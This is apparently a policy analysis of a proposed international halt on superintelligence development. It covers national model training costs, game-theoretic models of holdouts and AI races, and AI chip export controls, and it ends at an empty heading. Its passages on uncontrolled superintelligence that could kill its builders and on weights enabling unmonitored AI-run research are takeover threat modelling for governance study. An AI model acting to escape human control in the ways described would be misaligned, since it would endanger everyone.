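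Training a model on a few billion tokens of Thai will improve its Thai without making it much more capable in general. Heavier post-training can make it more capable, so the MIRI draft bans further training above 10^23 FLOP. That much computing costs about $190,000 at October's prices, so the draft would forbid training that nearly every government and many companies could afford.

### Training a mid-sized model from scratch

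Switzerland and South Korea have published enough about their national models to show what this takes.

| Model | Training compute | Chips and time | Approximate chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, Switzerland, 2025 | 6.7×10^24 FLOP | About 6 million chip-hours on Nvidia GH200s | $16 million |
| A.X K1, South Korea, January 2026 | 2×10^24 FLOP | 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200s for 73 days | $5–7 million |
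| A.X K2, South Korea, August 2026 | 1.7×10^24 FLOP | Budget of 512 Nvidia B200s for 70 days | $3 million |

The rental figures are what the chip-hours would have cost at market prices. They use $2.74 an hour for the first two models, which is slightly less than those newer chips cost to rent, and $3.68 for the B200, which is SemiAnalysis' figure for April 2026. The Swiss team used a public supercomputer. SK Telecom, the Korean telecoms company that led both Korean projects, bought its own chips for A.X K1.

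The Swiss figure for training compute comes from *Apertus* (2025), the model's technical report. The Korean figures come from the rule of thumb, counting only the weights used for each token. Both Korean models divide most of their weights among sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A.X K2 uses 33 billion of its 688 billion weights for each token and trained on 8.5 trillion tokens, so its total is 6 × 33 billion × 8.5 trillion. A.X K1 used the same number of weights per token and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, according to SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026).

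The Swiss chips each averaged about 3.1×10^14 useful operations a second, and those used for A.X K1 averaged between 2 and 3×10^14. The assumed rate of 4×10^14 is therefore somewhat optimistic for a newcomer. At the lower rates, 10^24 FLOP would cost perhaps $2.5 million to $4 million instead of about $2 million, an increase that would be unlikely to deter a government.

The Swiss total of chip-hours excludes failures, downtime and early performance problems. *Apertus* estimates that training the model on an established system would realistically take 4,096 chips for about 90 days, or 8.8 million chip-hours, nearly 50% more than the Swiss total. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the work of preparing the Swiss supercomputer, where storage was too slow and connections between chips were unstable. Its contributors came from two Swiss universities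 and the national supercomputing centre, and also from Nvidia and HPE, the American companies that supplied the chips and the machine.

DeepSeek's often-quoted figure of $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3 has the same limitation. It covers 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each and, as DeepSeek said, leaves out earlier research and experiments. Staff are an additional cost. A hundred engineers at $200,000 each, which would be modest pay for this work, cost $20 million a year, several times the chip rental for either Korean model. A government starting without a team would probably spend tens of millions of dollars on its first model of this size.

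That is still cheap compared with most of the nuclear programmes in the previous section, partly because SK Telecom built on other people's work. A.X K2 uses a method for handling long texts that DeepSeek published, and much of its English training data comes from a collection that Nvidia released. SK Telecom also generated some of the data with "stronger open-source models". Without this work, it would have had to do far more of the research itself. The catch-up cost, meaning the cost of building a model as capable as an existing one, therefore depends on how much the leading developers release.

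South Korea's experience also suggests that chips are scarcer than data. SK Telecom had collected about 16.2 trillion tokens for A.X K2 but used roughly half, because it lacked the computing power and time to train on the rest. The company reports that the new model still beat A.X K1 on every kind of test, by more than 30 percentage points on some, with about 15 percent less training compute. Such reductions in the compute needed greatly affect how long an agreement could last.

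*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a poorer country such as Brazil or Mexico could buy and power the H100s for a 3×10^24 FLOP run for $8 million to $14 million. This looks too low, because the paper assumes about 1.1×10^15 useful operations a second per chip, nearly three times the yardstick and more than three times what the Swiss achieved. At the yardstick speed, a 90-day run would need about 965 chips. At $33,000 per chip, plus 30 percent for the equipment around it, the hardware would cost about $41 million.

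Malagon and colleagues also describe a 16 percent Brazilian import duty, but their cost table does not appear to include it. With the duty, Brazil would pay about $48 million. That is still below the $52 million they took as the most either government could reasonably spend, based on a recent Mexican internet programme, so their conclusion still holds, though narrowly. Extending the run to 150 days would cut the number of chips, and the cost, by two-fifths, and either country would own the chips afterwards.

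### How many countries have tried

The CNAS index has grown from one project in January 2023 to 184 in 67 countries by mid-2026. Newcomers this year include Nepal, Ghana and Papua New Guinea. These totals overstate how many countries are building models. Infrastructure such as data centres makes up 59 percent of the projects and models only 32 percent, and two-fifths of the countries have just one project of any kind.

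As of June 2026, the index listed 21 projects to train a model from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. The number of countries involved may well be smaller, since the index counts projects. The 21 projects are about a third of the roughly 63 model projects on the index page, although CNAS's August analysis puts the share at 40 percent.

About two-thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion weights. Training a model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens would take about 8×10^22 FLOP, or $160,000 of chip time. That is well below the 10^24 FLOP at which the MIRI draft's ban begins. All of the from-scratch models lag far behind the frontier, according to CNAS, but they can still be useful. For example, the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents and found it better at this than one of Meta's models.

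Some governments have suitable computers but have not used them this way. Poland's Helios, a research supercomputer that began operating in 2024, has 440 GH200 chips. It could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 weeks if it ran nothing else and matched the speed the Swiss achieved on the same type of chip. The University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million to build a shared computing centre for African researchers. At the price Malagon and colleagues used, the full grant would buy about a hundred H100s, which could complete the same run in roughly ten months.

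### Matching and passing the frontier

Frontier developers mostly keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, and newer models may well have used more. Grok 4's estimated total is 500 times the MIRI draft's limit and about 300 times what A.X K2 used. At the yardstick speed, that much training would take 347 million chip-hours and cost about $950 million at October's rental price.

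Chips would be harder to find than money. To finish the run in 90 days, a developer would need about 161,000 H100s working together, and rental companies are unlikely to have that many idle. Buying them at $31,000 each would cost about $5 billion, not including buildings and networking. With cooling, they would draw close to 150 megawatts, whereas Malagon and colleagues expect a data centre in a Mexican or Brazilian city to need permits and grid upgrades at around one megawatt. Poland's Helios would take about 115 years to complete the same run. Even the cluster of more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips that Oracle operates for the government of Abu Dhabi would take about seven years at the speed SK Telecom planned for.

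Developing a frontier model also requires research, which adds to the cost of the final training run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing a handful of leading models, including GPT-4. Computing for experiments can cost more than the final run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments and on runs that never became products. A government that budgeted $1 billion for a frontier model because the final run cost that much would leave out much of the total cost.

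A few dozen countries spend more than $5 billion a year on their armed forces, so cost alone doesn't rule this out for them, but hardly any have spent on this scale so far. According to CNAS, the ten biggest spenders account for about 90 percent of the publicly disclosed investment in sovereign AI, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top group, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, which is too little to rent the chips for one training run the size of Grok 4's. The totals include everything from announced plans to money already spent, and CNAS's sources don't consistently distinguish between them.

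Matching the best existing AI models is easier than surpassing them, because a follower already knows what is possible and can often read how it was done. DeepSeek-V3 came close to the state of the art with far less training compute than the leading American companies were using. A developer trying to surpass every existing model has no published method to follow and no stronger model to generate training data, and it has to pay for its own failed experiments. Almost all the evidence that AI is cheap to build comes from followers, so we can infer little from it about what a country would need to build the first superintelligence.

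### Whose chips they are

About 90 percent of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI is in the United States and China, according to CNAS, which relies on a June 2025 count by Epoch AI. Epoch put the American share at about three-quarters and the Chinese at about 15 percent. These shares are uncertain because Epoch counted only the clusters it could identify, which it thought were no more than a fifth of the world total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also finds large-scale computing concentrated in a few countries.

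The remaining tenth belongs to everyone else, and most of it depends on American technology. Nvidia supplies chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index. More than three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects name a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have at least one American partner. CNAS finds it "hard to envision" any such computing project outside China becoming wholly independent of American technology in the near term. A government that builds its own data centre doesn't have to rely on an American cloud company, but it probably still uses American-designed chips.

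Most countries' ability to build AI depends partly on American policy. In November 2026 the United States announced that shipments of advanced chips to four countries in South-east Asia would need its permission. Such controls might not hold back a determined government, and they don't remove chips already delivered.

### Why the threshold matters

Two million dollars of chip time is enough to train a model to the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Switzerland and South Korea already have publicly backed models above that limit, and Poland has a machine that could train one. If "advanced AI" means a model above the limit, premise 2 is true of most governments, provided they can get a few hundred chips and a competent team.

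But nobody suggests that Apertus could destroy humanity. The drafters set the limit low to leave a wide safety margin as training methods improve. A country could break their rule cheaply and still be very far from the superintelligence that the rule is meant to prevent.

If an agreement set its limit near today's frontier, as a two-tier deal might, far fewer countries could build a system that crossed it. The United States and China could, and Japan and the United Arab Emirates might be able to in a few years if the United States kept selling them chips. Some other rich countries might too, if they spent enough. Most governments could run a model that was near the frontier a few months ago, but only because a company in one of the leading countries had published it.

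The objection holds only if a country that refused to join could build AI dangerous enough to make everyone else's restraint pointless. Running or copying an existing model is cheap, but that doesn't show that most governments could build such a system. It does mean that an agreement signed now would leave every country, whether or not it joined, with fairly capable AI, and that how many countries could go further would depend heavily on access to chips.

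## Would one country outside the agreement defeat it?

Some international efforts fail if a single country stays out, while others can succeed without dozens. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why cooperate?* (2007), sorts them by how many countries have to contribute. Anomaly's (2009) review of the book gives examples. One country with a good enough missile could deflect an asteroid for everybody. Slowing climate change depends on the total effort, so Monaco can stay out without making much difference. Eradicating polio takes every country, because the virus can spread again from wherever it survives.

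Premise 3 puts AI restraint in the same class as polio eradication, which Barrett calls a weakest-link good. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* illustrates the idea with dykes around an island, where the sea comes in over the lowest dyke however high the others are. For AI, the height of a dyke corresponds to the date on which someone builds superintelligence. The world gets its first superintelligence on the earliest of these dates, however cautious everyone else is.

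Yet raising the lowest dyke still helps, up to the height of the next lowest. Similarly, if the country closest to superintelligence stops, superintelligence is delayed until the next-closest country would have built it. On this view, a holdout limits how long a delay an agreement can achieve, which is a weaker claim than premise 3.

The comparison with polio is also imperfect. The virus can survive in any country, however poor, but only a country with enough chips and skilled staff can train a frontier model, so most governments could refuse to join without endangering anyone. A government might also stay outside an AI agreement because it expected to gain a great deal, whereas no government gains from having polio. Barrett has a separate chapter on "mutual restraint", meaning agreements about what states ought not to do, and a limit on AI seems to belong in that category.

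### Which danger is the agreement meant to prevent?

One country outside the agreement is enough to defeat it if the danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control. Such a system would threaten the members as well as the country that built it, wherever the data centre was. The agreement therefore has to stop anyone, anywhere, from building one for as long as the danger lasts.

Short of superintelligence, better AI might give a holdout a military advantage by helping it find more software flaws or plan operations faster. Members could respond with ordinary defences, alliances and AI of their own. They would be worse off facing two such rivals than none, but better off than if they faced ten, so limiting the number of holdouts would still help.

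AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) supports this view, though it was written to argue against treating AI like nuclear weapons. It argues that even a crude, old bomb transforms a country's position, while AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, whose value rises gradually as performance improves. If that's right, premise 3 fails for most purposes, because a holdout slightly ahead of the members would have only a slight advantage. The commentary concedes that superintelligence might be an exception, since it could give its creator a lasting lead, but calls the concept ambiguous and unproven.

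Misuse by criminals or terrorists is an intermediate case. Limiting the number of developers reduces the risk, because any developer's safeguards might fail or its model weights might leak. But a holdout that published the weights of a dangerous model would make it available to everyone at once. A two-tier deal could therefore survive a holdout that kept its models private much more easily than one that published them.

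### Why none is different from a few

A complete ban also gives outsiders more to gain than a partial limit does. If the United States and Russia agreed to keep 1,000 nuclear warheads each and one secretly built 800 more, it would still face devastating retaliation, so the extra warheads would gain it little. If they had agreed to keep none, the same 800 warheads would let it dominate the other. A stricter limit therefore increases the reward for exceeding it, including for a country that never accepted the limit.

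A cap on AI would resemble a world without nuclear warheads if a superintelligence gave its owner anything like a nuclear monopoly. But under the MIRI draft, members would keep their existing models, so most holdouts would start with no lead. Members would also keep monitored chips and people who know how to use them, so they could resume training if they noticed in time that a holdout was pulling ahead. A superintelligence might also kill its builders instead of giving them an advantage. A government that expected this would have no reason to want to be first, so the worry is mainly about governments that don't expect it.

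The nuclear regime had an easier problem to solve than an AI agreement would. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* describes proliferation as a large number of prisoner's dilemmas between local rivals, in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither armed. India's bomb mattered a great deal to Pakistan and hardly at all to Argentina, so the failure in South Asia mostly stayed there. But an uncontrolled superintelligence in India would matter as much to Argentina as to Pakistan.

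### Easy nukes

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

Secrecy would eventually fail, because other scientists would work it out. Governments could hardly confiscate all the world's glass, metal and batteries. A small fraction of people would want to destroy a city, whether out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened, and in a large population that would be many people. Bostrom calls those who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves "the apocalyptic residual".

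Bostrom then separates how easy a weapon is to make from how much damage it does. If a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to make, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could spend the year making a germ that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

Superintelligence, as MIRI describes it, is like the germ in that one success anywhere is enough to destroy the world. But it's much harder to make, and the organisations that might manage it are rich governments and large companies, few of which want that outcome.

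Bostrom has a separate category for powerful actors whose incentives push them towards catastrophe, and it seems to fit AI better. His example supposes that Manhattan Project scientists had calculated a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years of study to be sure. They would have wanted everybody to wait, but they might have gone ahead because they feared Hitler wouldn't wait. A government in that position is dangerous, but unlike a member of the apocalyptic residual, it might stop if others stopped too or changed what it stood to gain. That difference could disappear if AI became cheap enough for small groups to build.

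### Would a holdout restart the race?

A country outside the agreement might defeat it by frightening members into leaving, even if that country never built anything dangerous. The table shows when this would happen in a simple case where two countries, A and B, each decide whether to join the agreement or keep building. Each cell gives the value of the outcome to A and then to B, from 0 (worst) to 4 (best).

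| | B joins | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by joining if B joins (4 instead of 3) and by building if B builds (2 instead of 0). Both countries joining and both building are stable outcomes, so the result depends on trust. If A thinks B will join with probability *p*, joining is worth 4*p* to A and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Joining is better for A when *p* exceeds two-thirds.

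Now suppose there is an outsider, C, which will never join and has a 40 percent chance of building an AI that leaves any country that has stopped building with nothing. Suppose also that a country still building would stay ahead of C. Only the value of joint restraint changes, falling from 4 to 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

| With outsider C | B joins | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | 2.4, 2.4 | 0, 3 |
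| **A builds** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by building, whether or not B builds, and the same is true for B. Both therefore build and get 2 each, when they could have had 2.4 each if neither had built. C has turned a problem of trust into a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett (1999) writes that in a single round of that game, decentralisation "is fatal to the collective good", meaning that players won't cooperate without an authority over them.

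A weaker outsider does less harm to the agreement. Joint restraint remains stable as long as C's chance of success is below 25 percent, but A must be more confident that B will join as that chance rises. A has to be 77 percent sure if C's chance is 10 percent, and 91 percent sure if it is 20 percent.

The result also depends on what would happen if C succeeded. If C's AI would kill everyone, including countries still building, then a 40 percent chance that C succeeds lowers every number in the original table by 40 percent. If B joins, joining is then worth 2.4 to A and building is worth 1.8. A's best choice is the same as it was without C. A holdout could therefore defeat the purpose of an agreement without giving the members a reason to abandon it, unless they believed their own AI could protect them from the holdout's.

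People disagree about which table is closer to reality. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma argument for racing. It argues that advocates of racing underrate the risks and may overrate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to work out when pausing serves a state's own interests. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. They consider evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, where each is fairly sure that the more capable side will win. If the states think a disaster would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses only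 if the other does. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. A government that took human extinction seriously might well be above 8.9, in which case a country outside the agreement wouldn't draw it back into the race.

The same formulas show why a weaker state might become a holdout. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states behaved alike. A weaker state that races while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. It will do so unless it thinks a disaster would be at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, whereas the leader prefers to pause once that ratio reaches 1.4. If both states put the ratio between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the weaker state races.

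This probably understates the temptation, because a state that pauses in this model can still win. The model's "moratorium" means slow, careful development, whereas under an actual ban a lagging state that kept developing would have no competition. The work is also an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven contributors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

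*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a shared disaster deters a country only to the extent that the country's own restraint makes the disaster less likely. If someone else will probably cause it anyway, its size hardly affects the decision. A capable holdout is dangerous partly because it leads other governments to think the disaster will probably happen whatever they do.

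Suspicion of a holdout can have the same effect as a real one. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would each like to stop if the other did, but are unsure whether the other will ever stop. With little trust, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither firm gains by changing only its own) ends in disaster, even if both firms are willing to stop. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With a lot of trust, two willing firms are very unlikely to race forever.

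A second model by the same economists is more encouraging about outsiders who are far behind. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), safety research advances at a steady speed, and danger arises only when the most advanced firm gets ahead of that research. A firm that is behind adds no danger until it catches up. When the risk is high enough, the leader can pause while its rival keeps working, and both hold back once they are level. If the firms can hide their progress for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Both models have only two players, so neither shows directly how a third would affect a deal between the other two. But if danger does depend on the most advanced system, members can keep to the agreement until a holdout that is far behind gets close to catching up.

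### The number of racers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models any number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

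Suppose no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so its expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, so its expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

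| Teams | Chance of disaster, *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

These figures, which set μ at 1, suggest that an agreement that removed eight of ten racers would be well worth having, particularly if the remaining two didn't hate each other. A lone holdout would even be perfectly safe, because it would win however careful it was and so would take every precaution.

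Scher and his colleagues at MIRI would reject that last result, for a reason central to the dispute about premise 3. The model assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. MIRI argues for a halt because it believes nobody knows how to do this. People who think careful development is safe enough should mostly want fewer and friendlier racers, but those who agree with MIRI need there to be none.

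Adding teams to the race sometimes lowers the chance of disaster. If each team knows its own skill but not its rivals', only the less skilled teams cut corners, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be unskilled. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Roussel and colleagues cite this model when they predict that extra players would leave less room for a moratorium. Their prediction is right for most cases but not for this one.

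Armstrong and colleagues also find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's progress, which seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's case for openness. The difference is probably due to timing. In Armstrong's model, teams choose only once, and those that learn a rival is close are tempted to skimp on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other and respond, which is closer to how an agreement with inspections would work.

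### Ten holdouts or two

Suppose instead that an agreement covers everyone except a few countries able to build a superintelligence, and that each has a 2 percent chance of building one in any given year. The 2 percent is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. The chance that none of *k* holdouts succeeds in *t* years is 0.98 raised to the power *k* × *t*. For ten holdouts over ten years, that is 0.98^100, or 13 percent, which leaves an 87 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

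| Capable holdouts | Chance that at least one succeeds within 10 years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 34 |
| 2 | 33% | 17 |
| 5 | 64% | 7 |
| 10 | 87% | 3.4 |

Reducing the holdouts from ten to two would therefore cut the risk over a decade by more than half, and the risk would take nearly 14 years longer to reach 50 percent. If people used the extra time to make AI safer, the agreement could achieve its purpose with two countries still outside it.

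The gain from persuading a country to join also depends heavily on how many holdouts remain. Persuading one of ten lowers the ten-year risk by only about three percentage points, from 87 to 84 percent. Persuading one of the last two lowers it by 15 points, and persuading the last lowers it by 18. The objector is therefore right to worry most about the final holdout, though not for the reason given in premise 3. Because each country that joins makes it more valuable to persuade the next, members would have good reason to make the last two holdouts generous offers.

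This calculation assumes that each holdout's chance of success is independent of the others' and of what happened in earlier years, which is doubtful. If success depended entirely on a breakthrough that all the holdouts would read about at the same time, ten of them would succeed or fail together, and the ten-year risk would be 18 percent instead of 87 percent.

Uncertainty about the rate also affects the risk. Superintelligence may be out of reach for countries of this kind, which would make the true yearly chance zero, or the chance may be 4 percent. If the two are equally likely, the average is still 2 percent, but the ten-year risk from ten holdouts falls to 49 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that none of them can build it.

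Other connections between holdouts would raise the risk. They could share chips and researchers, or one could sell what it had learned to the rest, as A. Q. Khan's network did with centrifuges. One holdout's progress could also frighten its neighbours into trying harder. The yearly chance will probably grow as training gets cheaper, so a figure that is right in the first year may be much too low by the tenth.

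### How much time a partial agreement buys

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would cause a delay of about six months, and that the delay would be a couple of years if China paused too. China's participation would therefore add about a year and a half.

These figures measure how long others would need to reach the point where the leaders had stopped. Scher and colleagues add that it's unclear how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. If the leaders paused well short of it, the third developer would have to do the remaining research without anyone to copy, and the total delay could be considerably longer than two years. The delay might be only about two years if the leaders paused just before superintelligence.

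The estimates might also be too low if the pause stopped American and Chinese companies from publishing the models and methods that followers rely on. But researchers who lost their jobs under a pause might move to a country that hadn't joined and take their knowledge with them.

MIRI considers a couple of years far too short because it thinks a halt might have to last for decades. This is why its draft calls for global enforcement. But a government that mainly wanted time to repair its software before the next generation of AI could attack it might find two years very useful, even if several holdouts kept developing AI.

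## Could controls on AI chips do what controls on uranium and plutonium did?

Members of an AI agreement would have less to fear from countries that stay out if they could deny those countries chips. Governments failed to keep the physics of the atomic bomb secret, but they have had some success controlling the fissile material it needs. As a rule of thumb, the IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

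Uranium and plutonium are hard to produce, give off radiation, and can be weighed, all of which helps inspectors. Inspectors can also distinguish civil from military uranium, because most power reactors burn fuel enriched to less than 5 percent, far below what a bomb usually needs. A supplier can therefore sell a country reactor fuel without supplying bomb-grade uranium.

The AI Frontiers commentary against nuclear analogies describes the non-proliferation regime as an export cartel. Such a cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders can't get elsewhere, and the commentary argues that AI has no such input. But it exaggerates how well the nuclear regime fits this description. Kazakhstan, Canada, Australia, Namibia and several other countries mine uranium, and if Kemp is right about centrifuges, many developing countries could enrich it without help. The suppliers actually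 controlled ready-made plants, fuel and specialised parts, and by withholding these they mostly bought time. To match nuclear controls, chip controls would only have to delay countries by about as much.

### Chips on the same tests

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI chips are suited to controls because they are detectable, excludable (a supplier can refuse them to particular buyers) and quantifiable, and because very few companies make them. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives the same reasons and adds that frontier AI is impossible without large amounts of computing power.

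That last point is true of training. The board reports that the computing used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025), which argues that governments should treat AI chips like enriched uranium, cites a correlation of over 95 percent between a model's training compute and its scores on standard tests. But the correlation doesn't show how much computing a given ability requires, and that amount keeps falling. SK Telecom's second model beat its first with 15 percent less computing. Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, but nobody has found a similar minimum of computing for a dangerous AI.

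Individual chips are easy to count because each is a manufactured object with a known top speed, and a regulator can add the speeds together. American export rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 chip has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

AI chips would be hard to track because there are so many of them. Customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to July 2026, or about 8 percent, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026), so total revenue was close to $100 billion. At $40,000 each, that would buy well over two million H100s, enough for more than 125,000 clusters of 16, the largest size that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered.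 Nvidia sold fewer chips than that, since newer ones cost more and it also sells other equipment. But an inspectorate starting today would still have to trace several years of sales on this scale.

Large AI data centres are easier to detect than small ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes an international AI agency and a "Secure Chips Agreement", illustrates this with a photograph of a 960-megawatt Amazon data centre beside the nuclear power station that supplies it. Both would be hard to miss. But a single server with eight H100s fits in an office and gives off heat and noise but no radiation. The next section discusses how small a training project would have to be for inspectors to miss it.

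Controls on chips would be weakest at separating civil from military uses. Sastry and colleagues compare a chip's efficiency, in operations per watt, with the enrichment level of uranium. A regulator could set a limit on either measure, but a more efficient chip is better at everything, including translating documents and recommending films. Any grade of chip that is useful to a hospital could also be used to train a forbidden model. Regulators would therefore have to monitor what owners did with their chips or limit how many they had.

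In one respect, AI chips are easier to control than plutonium, which stays usable for thousands of years. Chips fail, and within a few years those that still work are slow compared with competitors' newer ones. If a country could not buy more, its stock would shrink.

A government without AI chips couldn't easily replace them with ordinary electronics. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest training run so far to use scattered computers reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. When many small chips train a model together, they spend most of their time waiting for data from one another. The essay cites Plan A's estimate that a frontier run would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. A government might conceivably conscript that many devices, but it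 couldn't do so secretly.

### Four companies and the governments above them

Making a frontier chip involves hundreds of suppliers, but at several steps the buyer has almost no choice.

| Step | Main suppliers outside China | Country | Chinese counterpart at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands | A prototype |
| Manufacture of the processor | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC, several years behind |
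| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT, several years behind |
| Design | Nvidia, followed by AMD, Google and others | United States | Huawei and others |

ASML is the only company that sells machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuits on silicon with light of a very short wavelength. The machine makes this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, and steers it with mirrors from the German company Zeiss. ASML builds the light sources in California, which gives the American government a say in who may buy the machines. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China.

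TSMC uses these machines to make about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN board. It then packages each processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Nvidia designs most of the chips but owns no factories.

The AI chip supply chain is narrower than the nuclear one. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use products on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, while some steps in chip-making have only one to three. Taiwan could stop most of the supply almost at once by blocking exports from TSMC's factories. South Korea could do much the same by withholding memory chips. A Dutch embargo would work more slowly because TSMC already has ASML's machines, but it needs ASML's spare parts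 and engineers to keep them running.

American controls reach furthest because US law claims authority over chips made anywhere with American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the latest US rule, issued in November 2026, preserves that claim for all destinations. Factories abroad must also presume that an advanced chip falls under American controls unless its designer is on an approved or authorised list. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that designers with headquarters in Israel cannot qualify as authorised, so some will face immediate disruption. If the American government can disrupt companies in a friendly country, it could presumably do the same to companies in a country that refuses to join an agreement.

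AI Frontiers accepts that the supply chain is concentrated in the same companies, but argues that this won't last because controls give Chinese companies a strong incentive to replace what they can't buy. It also cites smuggling and better training methods that make chips less decisive. The UN board itself mentions smuggling, and adds that developers can get around controls by renting chips in another country.

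The two sides disagree more about what counts as control than about the facts. If excluding a country means denying it chips permanently, AI Frontiers is probably right that nobody can do it. But its commentary accepts that export controls give "a window of time before competitors catch up". An agreement meant to delay superintelligence while researchers work on safety needs such a window, and chips are excludable enough for that purpose if the window is long.

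### Copied weights need few chips

Chip controls restrict training far more than they restrict use. A training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy about 161,000 H100s for three months, but two dozen H100s can run a large open-weight model, and no plausible embargo could keep that few out of a country. The nuclear regime never had this problem, because a country that stole a bomb design would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build the bomb.

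*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore proposes controlling weights as a second line of defence. It warns that someone could get round a ban on AI research by having AI systems do the research. They would need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model, so denying them either would help. AI companies could protect their weights with better security, and governments could restrict the publication of weights. The paper also suggests protecting training methods and data, and cites the American "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapon design is classified from the moment someone thinks of it. Most of what SK Telecom borrowed from DeepSeek and Nvidia was already public, so secrecy would apply mainly to future methods.

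### What American export controls have achieved

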